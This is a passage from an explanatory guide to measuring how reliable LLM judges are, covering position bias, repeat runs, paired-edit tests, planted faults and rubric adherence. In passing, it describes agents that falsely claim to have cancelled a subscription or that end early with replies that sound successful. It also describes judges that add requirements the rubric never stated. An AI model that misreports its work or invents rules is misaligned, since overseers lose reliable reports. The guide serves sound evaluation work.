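Yagubyan's experiment shows the same pattern. Two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, each compared 29 pairs of good answers 50 times at temperature 1. A single run matched the 50-run majority 86.6% of the time. On average, 3 runs were enough to match it 90% of the time and 11 runs to match it 95% of the time. The average hides a split between questions:

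| Questions | Runs for 90% | Runs for 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 14 stable ones | 1 | 3 |
| 15 unstable ones | 15 | more than 50 |

The paper's abstract gives 15 runs for 95% on the unstable questions, but its table gives 15 runs for 90%. Yagubyan also randomized the order of the answers between runs, so the numbers don't measure repeatability alone, and some of the changes may come from the order. At temperature 0, the share of runs outside the majority fell from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini.

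Ayyagari recommends at least five runs per judge for leaderboards, and Norman and colleagues recommend at least three. Either is enough to estimate a judge's average repeatability across many items, but not to show that the judge is consistent on any single item. A reply that the judge fails one time in ten will pass all five runs 59% of the time. If the five verdicts on a reply split three to two, sending it to a person is probably a better use of money than another ten runs.

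### Swapping the order of two answers

A judge that compares answers needs a further test, in which it sees every pair twice, with the answers in opposite orders. The test gives two measures:

- Flip rate is the share of pairs on which the verdict changes after the swap.
- Position bias is |P − 0.5|, where P is the share of all comparisons that the first answer wins and 0.5 is the share expected without bias.

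The two measures are related. If the judge has to choose a winner, a flip means that it chose the same position twice. Let a be the share of pairs on which it chose the first position both times, and b the share on which it chose the second both times. Then

flip rate = a + b, and position bias = |a − b| / 2.

The flip rate counts flips in both directions, which cancel out in the position bias. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026) reports the figures needed to show this. Four judges compared 1,200 pairs of summaries of 200 Guardian science articles, with the article placed either before or after the two summaries. The position bias here is calculated with the formula above.

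| Judge | Article placed | First chosen twice | Second chosen twice | Flip rate | Position bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | after | 11.3% | 12.3% | 23.7% | 0.005 |
| GPT-5-mini | before | 15.4% | 11.7% | 27.1% | 0.019 |
| GPT-5-mini | after | 8.4% | 40.2% | 48.6% | 0.159 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | before | 52.3% | 1.0% | 53.3% | 0.256 |

GPT-OSS-120b has almost no position bias, but its choice depended on the order for nearly a quarter of the pairs, so reporting only the bias would miss this inconsistency.

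GPT-5-mini's two rows differ only in the article's position in the prompt. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge tended to prefer the summary next to the article. Position bias therefore depends on the prompt layout as well as the model, and a team that moves the returns policy from the top of the prompt to the bottom should repeat the swap test. The summaries were near-paraphrases of similar length, so these flip rates are higher than a team would expect on pairs with a clear winner.

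Position bias also depends on the task. Norman and colleagues measured a position bias of only 0.041 for Claude Haiku 4.5 on MT-Bench. *BayesJudge* (2026) reports that the same model strongly preferred the second position when comparing summaries. Among 908 pairs affected by order, it chose whichever summary came second both times on 794 and whichever came first both times on one.

### How a repeatable judge can still be biased

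Norman and colleagues ran both tests on 17 judges, seven of which are shown in the table. The repeatability and position bias figures are for MT-Bench, and JudgeBench is the harder set.

| Judge | Repeatability (alpha) | Position bias | Flip rate, MT-Bench | Flip rate, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 0.192 | 18.9% | 36.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.988 | 0.125 | 12.2% | 21.9% |
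| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.977 | 0.038 | 3.5% | 2.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.959 | 0.047 | 12.7% | 38.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.958 | 0.004 | 3.8% | 2.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.954 | 0.057 | 7.7% | 25.3% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.888 | 0.020 | 18.1% | 15.6% |

The two most repeatable judges also had the largest position bias. The repeat test keeps the order fixed, so a preference for one position affects every run in the same way and causes no disagreement between runs. A judge that always picks the first answer has perfect repeatability, a position bias of 0.5 and a flip rate of 100%. A judge that picks at random, with equal odds, agrees with itself only half the time but has no position bias. Repeatability and position bias therefore need to be measured separately. Norman and colleagues call the two measures mathematically orthogonal, which is a slight overstatement, because a judge can reach the maximum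 bias only if it is perfectly repeatable.

The flip rate includes random variation in the judge's verdicts, which the position bias does not. Qwen and MiniMax flipped about equally often on MT-Bench, but Qwen's flips mostly favored one position, while MiniMax's favored each position roughly equally. To separate random variation from the effect of order, a team can run each order several times. If two runs in the same order disagree on 5% of pairs and two runs in opposite orders disagree on 17%, the order accounts for roughly 12 percentage points of the disagreement.

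The published bias figures are somewhat uncertain. With forced choices, position bias can't exceed half the flip rate, but the published bias does for nine of the 17 judges on MT-Bench. Qwen's bias of 0.192 would require a flip rate of at least 38%, and the table gives 18.9%. The numbers would roughly fit if the published bias were a − b rather than (a − b)/2. Qwen would then have chosen its favored position about 60% of the time, not 69%, and the biases of both Qwen and Gemini 2.5 Flash would fall below the 0.10 threshold that Norman and colleagues treat as severe. Ties, or differences between the runs behind each figure, might also explain the mismatch. Whichever explanation is right, a repeatable judge can still be biased.

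Order mattered more on harder items for most judges. The average flip rate rose from 9.9% on MT-Bench to 17.3% on JudgeBench, while average repeatability fell only from 0.944 to 0.913. In the published table, the flip rate rose by at least half for ten of the 17 judges, although the paper's text gives the figure as seven of sixteen. It fell for four, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On questions with one correct answer, such as those in JudgeBench, a flip directly lowers accuracy because the judge is right in one order and wrong in the other. If the judge always picks a winner, its accuracy over both orders is at most 1 − (flip rate / 2), or 81% for GPT-4o-mini.

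Most of these judges ran with little or no built-in reasoning, though GPT-OSS-120b and MiniMax M2.7 were exceptions. The evidence is mixed on whether reasoning reduces order effects. In *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (2026), a model with 9 billion parameters answered two-option questions from a test of social bias. Swapping the options changed its answer on 40–67% of items with reasoning on, depending on the category, and on 18–27% with it off. This result comes from one small model doing a task other than judging.

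*Tampered ML* (2026) uses a task closer to judging. Models compared an original machine-learning study design with a version containing a planted flaw, and often identified the original in only one of the two orders. When Claude Opus 4.6 was right in only one order, its explanation correctly described the flaw 92% of the time, so it could find the flaw, but whether it did depended on the order. Yet Opus had almost no position bias in Norman and colleagues' test, which is another reason to run the swap test on the real task with the planned reasoning settings.

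### Stable verdicts with unstable reasons

A judge can also give the same verdict with a different justification each time. Shergadwala (2026), in *The Stability Trap*, tested this at Workday, a human-resources software company. Four models wrote 320 performance reviews and career statements from invented employee data. The same four then judged every text against yes-or-no criteria, 90 times each at temperature 0, and justified each answer.

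To compare the justifications, Shergadwala extracted the main evidence from each one, such as a number or a quoted phrase, and grouped near-identical evidence together. Reasoning stability is the size of the largest group as a share of all runs. The verdicts agreed over 99% of the time for both objective and subjective criteria, but reasoning stability varied enormously:

| Criterion | Reasoning stability |
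|---|---|
| The review has at most 200 words | 19% |
| The career vision is action-oriented | 35% |
| The review avoids corporate jargon | 76% |
| The review includes at least two project examples | 96% |
| The review contains a specific phrase about growth | 99% |

For example, a judge checking whether a review is under 200 words might count 185 words on one run and 192 on the next. It passes the review both times, although at least one count is wrong. If the review were actually 204 words long, the judge could undercount on every run and wrongly pass it each time.

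A judge can give different reasons on repeated runs without making an error. To show that a text is action-oriented, it could reasonably cite "transform" on one run and "lead" on another, and the method would count these as different. A changing reason proves an error only when the question has a single right answer, such as the word count. Instability also varies by criterion in other work. *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025) found that judges rating how efficiently an AI agent had worked gave very similar rationales across runs.

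The 99% agreement is also somewhat suspect. On one criterion, 99.8% agreement came with a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for several raters) of only 0.523. Shergadwala attributes the low value to a statistical artifact that arises when nearly all the verdicts are the same. That is fair, but it also means that the data provide little evidence of how stable the judge is on the rarer verdict. A team should report repeatability separately for acceptable and faulty items.

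Shergadwala recommends using ordinary code for word counts, format checks and exact matches, and using the judge for criteria code can't check. For those criteria, a team can read the justifications from several runs of the same item, especially any that contain numbers, dates or quotations. If a judge fails the boots reply every time but cites a 14-day limit on one run and a 30-day limit on another, it isn't reliably reading the policy.

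### Separating stability from agreement with people

A judge's scores vary partly because the work varies and partly because the judge is unreliable. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* separates the two with a method from educational testing, where it serves to tell a student's ability apart from the properties of the exam questions. Each item has a hidden quality, θ, and the probability that the judge gives it a score of at least k is

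P(score ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(θ − βₖ))).

The threshold βₖ is the quality at which the judge has a 50% chance of giving a score of k or higher. The slope α shows how sharply the judge separates items just below a threshold from those just above it. The study scored each item with four versions of the judge's prompt, the original and three with trivial changes such as typos. It let α and β differ between versions but kept each item's quality, θ, the same, so it could attribute differences between versions to the prompt.

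A judge first has to pass two checks that need no human ratings. One is how much the spread of quality within each score level varies between prompt versions, which should be under 10% of its average. The other is marginal reliability, the share of variation in estimated quality that reflects real differences between items instead of uncertainty in the estimates:

ρ = variance of estimated θ / (variance of estimated θ + average uncertainty variance).

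This should be above 0.7. None of the seven models passed both checks on every criterion.

GPT-4o's results show why the comparison with people comes after these checks. When it rated whether summaries were consistent with their sources, it easily passed both stability checks, with 5% variation and a ρ of 0.91. But the gap in estimated quality between its lowest and highest scores was 1.89 times the gap for human raters. Prompt instability can't explain that difference, so the team would know to look at how the judge uses the scale.

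However, the comparison with people covers only the range and distribution of estimated quality, not whether the judge and the people gave high scores to the same items. A judge could match the human distribution perfectly while ranking the items in the opposite order, so a team that uses this method still needs to compare the judge's scores with human labels item by item.

*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) made that comparison for two small judge models that can run on a local computer. Nine people and both models scored 300 answers from 0 to 100, and each model scored every answer three times.

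| | LLaMA-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Same score on all three runs | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Correlation with average human score | 0.275 | 0.340 |
| Average error | 27.7 points | 18.6 points |
| Average score compared with people's | 23.0 points higher | 9.5 points higher |

The more repeatable judge was the less accurate one, so a team that chose between the two by repeatability would have chosen the wrong one. Disagreement among the people can't explain the low correlations, since any two people's judgments correlated at 0.967 on average. Both judges are old and weak, and the answers came from GPT-2, a tiny model from 2019, so today's judges would probably do much better.

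### What averaging and order-swapping can repair

Averaging several runs reduces random error. If the runs are independent, the average of R scores has 1/R of the random variance of a single score. The gain in reliability follows from a standard formula, in which r is the reliability of one run:

reliability of the average = R × r / (1 + (R − 1) × r).

In *Can LLMs Do Rocket Science?* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 20 solutions to a space-mission problem five times each. The reliability of a single run was 0.748 and that of the five-run average was 0.937, as the Spearman-Brown formula predicts. Collecting more runs without averaging them does not make the judge more reliable. *Rating Roulette* (2025) found no significant change in judges' agreement with themselves when the number of runs increased from three to five, because extra runs only measure the same instability more precisely.

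Averaging does not remove errors that recur on every run. Tiwari's correlations already used the average of three scores, and LLaMA's scores were still 23 points too high. Majority voting has the same limit. A judge that passes the 60-day boots reply on 80% of runs will pass it almost every time by majority vote over fifteen runs.

Order-swapping addresses one recurring error, a judge's preference for a position. The usual rule is to accept a winner only if it wins in both orders and to call everything else a tie. Neither system then gains from coming first, but the judge may pick a winner for few of the pairs. With the article placed first, DeepSeek-V3.1 named a consistent winner on only 47% of Zarei and colleagues' pairs.

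Letting the judge declare a tie, with no other change, increased the total disagreement between orders in six of eight settings. Often the judge chose a winner in one order and a tie in the other. DeepSeek almost never used the tie option, yet its disagreement rate rose from 53% to 70% with the article first. Zarei and colleagues had more success when the judge assessed each criterion separately and wrote an analysis of the summaries before choosing. Adding both the analysis and the tie option to criterion-by-criterion judging cut disagreement by 44–65%. The judges then called a tie in both orders on more than half of the comparisons and named a consistent winner on only 9–29%. Without human ratings, there is no way to know whether those ties were correct.

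Swapping also can't correct a mistake that the judge makes in both orders. A judge that prefers the friendlier reply to the accurate one will choose the 60-day promise in either position and score perfectly on both consistency tests.

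## Edits that should and should not change the verdict

A paired-edit test checks whether a judge responds to quality. The team makes two copies of a reply the judge has already graded. It edits the first without affecting quality, such as by splitting a paragraph in two, and makes a small change that matters in the second, such as turning "30 days" into "60 days". The judge then grades each copy in a fresh request, under the same criterion. The verdict should stay the same for the first copy and change for the second.

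Whether an edit should change the verdict depends on the criterion, not on the size of the edit. Changing one digit makes the boots reply wrong, while rewriting the whole reply in formal language can leave it just as accurate. That rewrite should not change the verdict of a judge that checks accuracy, but it should change the verdict of one that checks for a friendly tone.

### Invariance and sensitivity

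Chen and colleagues define two rates for this test:

- Invariance, S, is the share of harmless edits after which the verdict stays the same.
- Sensitivity, R, is the share of quality-changing edits after which the verdict changes. (It has nothing to do with the number of runs, also called R above.)

A useless judge can get a perfect score on either S or R, so a team that measures only one of them could mistake it for a good judge. A judge that passes everything has an S of 1 and an R of 0, while one that changed its verdict after every edit would have an S of 0 and an R of 1.

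Averaging the two rates doesn't help much. Both of these judges average 0.5, and so does a judge that tosses a coin. Any judge that can't tell the two kinds of edit apart changes its verdict equally often after both, so its R equals 1 − S and its average is 0.5. The average also hides which error a judge makes. A judge with an S of 0.98 and an R of 0.40 misses most faults, while one with 0.69 on both changes its verdict after nearly a third of harmless edits, yet both average 0.69.

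R counts a change in either direction, so a judge gets credit even if it fails the correct reply and passes the wrong one. When the team has planted the fault itself, it knows which copy should fail and can use a stricter measure. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, calculates

Δ = (pairs where only the faulty copy fails − pairs where only the original fails) / all pairs.

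Δ is the share of faulty records a judge flags minus the share of clean originals it flags, which is Youden's J calculated on matched pairs. The originals are essential because without them, a judge that flags everything looks accurate. In *trajectory-judge*, a model with 8 billion parameters caught 99% of the faults planted in records from a simulated support desk, but it also flagged all 100 clean records, so its Δ was about zero.

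### Comparing judges at the same invariance

A judge's S and R depend on the pass mark. Suppose a lenient judge gives the correct boots reply 9 out of 10 and the 60-day version 7. With a pass mark of 5, both replies pass and the judge appears to have missed the error. With a pass mark of 8, the 60-day version fails, so the judge catches the error. But a stricter mark can make harmless edits change the verdict, for example if new formatting lowers a score from 8 to 7. If two judges return only "pass" or "fail", comparing their R partly compares how lenient they are.

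Chen and colleagues avoid this problem by asking every judge for a score and setting the cutoff themselves. They calculate S and R at each cutoff, then compare the judges' R at cutoffs where S is at least 0.90. The method works with any judge that can give scores, but it works less well if the judge uses only a few distinct scores. GLM-4.7 Flash had two usable cutoffs and Claude Haiku 4.5 had nine, so coarse scoring could explain part of the difference between them. A team using this method should choose the cutoff on one set of items, measure S and R on another, and deploy the judge with that cutoff.

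### Claims that cover more and claims that commit harder

The criterion in Chen and colleagues' experiment was whether a scientific claim goes beyond its evidence. Some edits made a claim cover more cases, for example by changing "some" to "all". Others made the claim stronger without adding cases, by deleting a hedge such as "may", dropping the conditions under which researchers saw the effect, or adding a word like "substantially". In the shop, "free returns on all footwear" covers more than "free returns on boots", and "refunds arrive within a week" is stronger than "refunds usually arrive within a week".

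One model wrote the edits and a model from a different family screened them. Three people then decided whether each edit made the sentence claim more, because if models had decided, the test might only have measured whether models agree with each other. The final set had 246 harmful edits and 96 harmless ones. Seven judges, from families that had neither written nor screened the edits, graded the sentences across four domains.

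| Judge | S | R | R, claim covers more | R, claim commits harder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.917 | 0.561 | 0.629 | 0.500 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 0.906 | 0.447 | 0.474 | 0.423 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.968 | 0.408 | 0.474 | 0.349 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0.958 | 0.309 | 0.405 | 0.223 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.906 | 0.245 | 0.362 | 0.140 |
| GLM-4.7 Flash | 0.979 | 0.168 | 0.239 | 0.107 |
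| Llama 4 Scout | 0.979 | 0.093 | 0.095 | 0.092 |
| Average | 0.945 | 0.319 | 0.383 | 0.262 |

S is high partly because Chen and colleagues chose cutoffs that kept it above 0.90. At those cutoffs, the judges missed about two thirds of the changes that people saw. A coin toss would have a higher R than six of the seven judges, though its S would be only 0.5. All seven are small or inexpensive models, and a team considering a larger one should expect different figures.

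Every judge noticed edits that broadened a claim more often than edits that made it firmer, although the difference was tiny for Llama 4 Scout. Judges noticed deleted hedges least often, at 21.0%, and stronger quantifiers and extensions to a new domain most often, at 44.5% each. However, they noticed dropped conditions, which make a claim firmer, 37.9% of the time, more often than two of the four kinds of broadening. Results for each kind of edit are therefore more useful than the two group averages. According to the paper's abstract, the two groups also respond in opposite ways when a prompt demands accuracy, but the body lists that experiment as not measured.

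### RAND's Judge Reliability Harness

Dev and colleagues built a tool that generates edits like these automatically. In their experiments, GPT-4o-mini wrote the edits, Gemini 3 Pro checked that each had the intended effect, and a person could then accept, change or reject it. The harness makes four main kinds of edit:

- A label flip rewrites the answer so that the correct verdict reverses, while keeping the topic and overall structure.
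- A layout change adds or removes blank lines, spaces or indentation without touching the words.
- A paraphrase changes the wording but not the meaning.
- A length change makes the answer longer or shorter with the same facts.

Editing the record of an AI agent takes more steps, because changing one message can make it contradict a later one. A planning model chooses which messages to change, and an editing model rewrites them one at a time. A third model keeps a summary of the changes so that later edits fit the earlier ones. A fourth can check whether the finished record breaks or satisfies the rubric as intended.

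Dev and colleagues tried the harness on student essays scored from 1 to 6 (Persuade) and on two safety benchmarks with pass-or-fail verdicts (HarmBench and FORTRESS). They report using ten items per test. The table shows how often the verdict matched the expected one, averaged over four judges.

| Test | Persuade | HarmBench | FORTRESS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical repeat | 37.5% | 68.2% | 83.3% |
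| Layout change (three versions) | 35.0–52.5% | 50.0–61.7% | 72.5–82.5% |
| Paraphrase | 60.0% | 71.7% | 57.5% |
| Longer answer | 42.5% | 76.7% | 65.0% |
| Shorter answer | 47.5% | not reported | 72.5% |
| Label flip | not run | 63.3% | 50.0% |

The first row casts doubt on Dev and colleagues' conclusion that layout changes disrupt judges more than wording changes do. On Persuade, the judges matched the expected score on only 37.5% of unedited items, no better than on most of the layout tests. The harness also compares each verdict with the expected label instead of with the judge's own verdict on the original, so a judge that was wrong before the edit fails the invariance test even if the edit doesn't change its verdict. A team using the tool should record the verdict on each original and on an unedited repeat, then count only the changes after an edit that exceed those on the repeat.

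The harness's overall averages can also hide a lack of sensitivity. On FORTRESS, seven of the eight tests expect the verdict to stay the same. A judge that was right about every original and then never changed its verdict would average 87.5% without catching a single label flip. The best real judge, Llama 4 Maverick, averaged 78.75%.

Human reviewers did most of their work on AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful requests to AI agents. They had to change at least one message in 14 of the 16 records that were supposed to break the rubric, mainly because GPT-4o's safety guardrails interfered with the editing. They changed only 2 of the 16 records that were supposed to comply, and none of the edits on the other three benchmarks.

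Claude Opus 4.5 judged 11 of the 16 rule-breaking records correctly (68.75%), while each of the other three judges got 14 right (87.5%). Even if Claude and another judge differed on only three records, a gap this large would arise by chance a quarter of the time between equally accurate judges. The result justifies testing Claude on more records, but not rejecting it.

### Length and formatting

Length bias is hard to measure because longer answers often contain more information. When Zarei and colleagues had four judges compare pairs of news article summaries, the longer summary won 74% of the pairs that had a winner, although the average difference in length was only 13 or 14 words. When they held every summary to about a tenth of its article's length, the longer one won 57%. The drop doesn't show whether the judges had been rewarding extra words or extra facts.

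*Judging the Judges* (2026) uses two edits to distinguish a preference for length from a preference for completeness. One pads an answer with filler, and the other cuts an answer short, leaving it less complete. All five judges preferred the complete answer to the shortened one, in 88% to 100% of cases. On the filler test, most leaned towards the padded answer, while Claude Sonnet 4 preferred the concise one. A team needs both edits because a judge biased towards short answers would do well on the filler test alone. *BabelJudge* (2026) similarly adds steps to an agent's record and checks whether the judge prefers the longer version.

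Norman and colleagues found almost no length bias on MT-Bench, with values below 0.011 for all 21 judges. They warn against generalizing from this, since they used one prompt and one way of measuring length. Length may also matter less when one answer is clearly better, which is common on MT-Bench but rare among near-identical summaries.

The evidence on formatting is mixed as well. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, formatting edits changed 2.9% of verdicts, more formal wording changed 5.3% and reordered clauses changed 8.4%, again at cutoffs chosen to keep such changes rare. A judge whose verdicts don't change under these edits may still be weak in other ways. *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* (2026) ranked five judges of edited images by invariance, agreement with people and stability. From one measure to the next, 8 of 20 pairs of judges swapped order, when 10 would be expected if the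 measures were unrelated.

### Planted defects in the work of AI agents

One faulty step is easy to miss in an agent's long record. In *Time to REFLECT*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) planted faults in the work of research agents, which search for sources and write reports from them. Each of their 472 pairs contains an original and a copy with one fault, such as an invented citation, a search that omits one of the user's conditions, or a report that leaves part of the question unanswered. Fourteen judges scored the two versions separately, and a judge succeeded on a pair if it gave the original the higher score.

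| Where the fault was | Pairs | Best judge | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 140 | GPT-OSS-120B | 45.7% |
| Use of tools | 132 | GPT-5.3-Codex | 54.5% |
| Final report | 200 | GPT-5.3-Codex | 47.5% |

Equal scores counted as failures, so these rates don't mean that the judges did worse than guessing. A judge that rates a long record from 1 to 5 on a few dimensions will often give both versions the same scores. Qwen3-32B failed on all 140 reasoning pairs, which random scoring would almost never do, so it probably gave most of them equal scores. If people see only the scores, a tie still leaves the fault undetected.

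Judges did better when they scored only the faulty step, with the earlier steps for context, than when they scored the whole record. On reasoning faults, GPT-5.4 rose from 37.1% to 55.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 24.1% to 55.4%. Part of this gain comes from telling the judge where to look. In real use nobody knows which step is faulty, so the judge would have to score every step and could raise a false alarm on each. But scoring the whole record worked better for some faults that build up gradually, such as drifting off topic.

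A judge can only catch a fault that shows up in what it receives. Ghafouri planted 416 faults, including tenfold overdoses and skipped laboratory tests, in records of agents working with a simulated hospital system. Six judges examined the records with different amounts of evidence but the same instruction to check each step.

| What the judge saw | Δ, final answer unchanged by the fault | Δ, final answer changed | False alarm rate |
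|---|---|---|---|
| Task and final answer | −0.01 | 0.00 | 54% |
| The above and the agent's actions | 0.46 | 0.16 | 39% |
| The above and the hospital system's responses | 0.81 | 0.68 | 7% |
| The above and the agent's reasoning | 0.81 | 0.59 | 6% |

The first row must be zero where the answer didn't change, because the judge received the same text for both versions. Showing judges the hospital system's responses made a large difference, while showing them the agent's reasoning made them slightly worse at catching faults that changed the answer. Misreported clinical values were the hardest faults to catch, with a Δ of 0.45 even when the judge saw everything. Ghafouri read 40 explanations from judges that had passed a record, and nine acknowledged that a value contradicted the patient's record but didn't treat this as a reason to fail the work.

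The wording of a planted fault can also affect the result. In *trajectory-judge*, a model with 14 billion parameters checked each step of a support agent's work. It caught every fault of four types and raised no false alarms on 100 clean records. A fifth type was an invented promise at the end of the reply, worded in four ways. The model caught the one about a voucher all 8 times, but caught the other three only once in 42 attempts combined. One missed sentence was a claim that the agent had also cancelled a subscription, although the record contained no cancellation. Each type of fault needs several wordings, because a test with only the voucher sentence would have given this judge a perfect score.

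Missing information is even harder for a judge to detect. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) corrected notes of medical consultations against the transcripts, then planted faults in them. Eight judge designs scored each flawed note against its corrected version, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. They reached 0.79 to 0.94 when something was added or altered, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when a fact was missing. Rewording the prompt and taking votes did not make the judges usable for detecting omissions. Having the judge list the facts in the consultation and check the note for each one helped more. The best version caught 36.9% of notes with omissions, with 6.2% false alarms. The shop could similarly have its judge check each returns answer against a list of the conditions it must mention, such as the boots being unworn.

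### Who checks the edits

These results all depend on the edits having their intended effects. If a supposedly harmful edit leaves the reply correct, a judge that rightly keeps its verdict scores lower on sensitivity. A judge also scores lower on invariance if it rightly fails a reply because a supposedly harmless edit added a false claim.

Edits often change a claim they were meant to preserve or fail to remove a fact they were meant to delete. Chen and colleagues' model padded sentences with phrases such as "as is well known", which sound like filler but claim something the evidence doesn't support. Annotators said that two thirds of the first 46 edits had changed the claim. Three rewrites of the prompt failed to stop this, but a program that rejected a fixed list of phrases cut the share to 10.9%. The annotators still disagreed too often about edits that made sentences longer, so the published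 S includes no length edits. Fox and colleagues had trouble with deletions because medical notes often repeat a fact. Of 126 attempts to remove a fact completely, only 71 passed their checks.

Using a model as the only checker of the edits can make the test too easy. An early version of Chen and colleagues' pipeline kept an edit only if a model agreed that it strengthened the claim. The model rejected all 12 edits that worded a claim more firmly, judging that the text had changed but not in a way that mattered. Such a filter removes the edits that judges tend to miss. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026), which plants errors in medical answers, combines a model's check with programmatic checks and clinician review.

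How people check the edits matters too. Chen and colleagues' annotators didn't know which sentence had been edited. In REFLECT, two annotators confirmed that the edited copy had the fault, that the original didn't, and that the edit had caused no other major failure. Their kappa was 0.86, but they were shown the name of the intended fault and the changed words highlighted, which makes it easier to agree. Their labels show that the fault is there, but are weaker evidence that a reader would notice it unprompted or think it serious.

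Code can make some edits more reliably than a model. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) plants errors in maths solutions by replacing one number that is 40% to 70% of the way through and doesn't appear in the question or the answer. The shop could use a short script to change "30 days" to other periods in correct replies. Someone who knows the policy should then read the edited replies mixed in with unedited ones, since the script might also change a 30-day delivery estimate.

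Even when the planted error is well made, a judge may correctly fail the copy for the wrong reason. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) has a second model read the judge's explanation and gives credit only if the explanation names the planted error. A general remark that the other answer is more accurate doesn't count.

Planted faults may also be easier to catch than real ones. The 14-billion-parameter judge in *trajectory-judge* caught 44 of 50 planted cases in which the agent stopped too early. When a real model ran the support desk, a rule-based checker found 13 episodes with the same type of fault, and the judge flagged only 6 of them. Most of the 7 it missed ended with a reply that sounded as if the agent had solved the problem. None of the planted cases ended that way. A team should therefore add real faults to the test as it finds them and report their catch rate separately.

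## Adherence to the rubric

A judge can agree with people without following the rubric, because its default standard for a good answer often gives the same verdict. Suppose the shop's rubric passes only replies that mention that the boots must be unworn. Careful replies usually include this condition and careless ones tend to omit it, so a judge that passes careful-looking replies might match the experts on 90% of items. But it would also pass a warm, accurate reply that omits the condition, and its verdicts would stay the same if the shop removed the condition from the rubric.

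*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, which introduces the RuVerBench benchmark, describes a case in which a criterion required a coding agent to address the user in Chinese. The user had written in English, the agent replied in English, and DeepSeek V4 Pro passed the reply because the two languages matched. Replying in the user's language is usually sensible, but here it did not meet the criterion.

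A quick first check is to run the judge on the labelled set with and without the rubric. *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) uses this comparison to test whether a rubric helps a judge predict people's preferences. If agreement with the labels barely changes, the labelled set can't show whether the judge uses the rubric. The team then needs more items on which the rubric and ordinary taste lead to different verdicts.

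### Accuracy on single criteria

The most direct test gives the judge one answer and one criterion, and compares its yes or no with a reference label. *RUBRICEVAL* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) builds 3,486 such items from existing instruction-following benchmarks. People wrote or checked all the criteria. The answers came from open models and contain those models' own mistakes rather than planted ones.

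Models supplied the labels. Four judges first assessed all the criteria for an answer in one pass, and Pan and colleagues dropped every criterion on which the four agreed. The judges then assessed each remaining criterion in a separate call. Criteria on which they now agreed went into an easy set of 2,034 items. Where they still disagreed, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1 read the judges' reasons and gave their own verdicts. Criteria on which those two models agreed went into a hard set of 1,452 items. The table shows balanced accuracy, on which guessing scores 50%.

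| Judge | Easy set | Hard set |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | not tested | 84.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | not tested | 83.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 89.6% | 75.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | not tested | 72.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 89.9% | 63.9% |
| GPT-4o | 84.4% | 56.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | not tested | 55.7% |

The benchmark started from 20,685 criteria and kept only some of those on which judges had disagreed, so GPT-4o's 56% doesn't mean that it misjudges nearly half of ordinary criteria. The differences among the top scores mean little, because people agreed with only 85% of the labels in a check of 160 items. o3 helped set the labels, which may have raised its score, although DeepSeek-R1 also helped and scored only 73.6%.

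RuVerBench has better labels. Two groups of people independently labelled all 2,458 items, agreed on 90.4% of them, and settled the rest by going back to the evidence. The labelling took about 500 hours. 1,615 items concern research reports, which average 7,100 tokens (word fragments). The other 843 concern the records of coding agents, which average 49,400 tokens.

Gemini 3.1 Pro did best on the research reports, with a balanced accuracy of 94.7%, and GPT-5.4 did best on the coding records, with 89.4%. The two groups of people who did the same work averaged 94.5% and 90.5% against the final labels, so the best judges were about as accurate as people. A judge with a good average can still be weak on one type of criterion. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 87.8% on criteria about an agent's planning but 72.1% on criteria about its use of tools.

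The researchers read the judges' mistakes and found two common kinds. Some judges accepted partial compliance, as when Qwen3.5-27B passed a table row that lacked several of the required fields. Others added requirements to the rubric. For example, Claude Opus 4.7 failed an answer that described a filter for copied code because the answer didn't explicitly call the filter a necessary safeguard.

Telling a judge to be strict helps if the judge is too lenient but can make an already strict one worse. On a sample of the coding items, a prompt that demanded explicit and complete compliance raised Qwen3.5-27B's score by 11.8 points and lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2. The team therefore needs to know whether its judge is too lenient or too strict before changing the prompt.

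### One criterion per call or the whole checklist

A rubric with ten criteria needs ten calls if the judge assesses them separately, so many teams put the whole list in one prompt. Pan and colleagues compared the two methods on a sample of their items, with and without asking the judge for reasons before its verdict.

| Judge and output | Whole checklist in one call | One criterion per call |
|---|---|---|
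| GPT-4.1, verdict only | 63.4% | 75.5% |
| GPT-4.1, reasons first | 70.4% | 82.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, verdict only | 61.0% | 69.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, reasons first | 69.9% | 77.4% |

Judging each criterion in a separate call helped, and so did written reasons. But Pan and colleagues built the benchmark in a way that favours separate calls. It contains only criteria that had caused disagreement when judges saw the whole checklist, and the labels in the easy set are the verdicts judges gave in separate calls. The true advantage of separate calls is probably smaller than it appears in the table.

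RuVerBench's human labels allow a fairer comparison, and they show that the effect of putting several criteria in one call depended on the material being judged. For research reports, using two to four criteria per call changed the judges' scores by between −6.5 and +2.3 points. For coding records, every judge lost accuracy when a call held four or five criteria. With five, Kimi K2.6 lost 20 points and GLM-5.1 lost 35.

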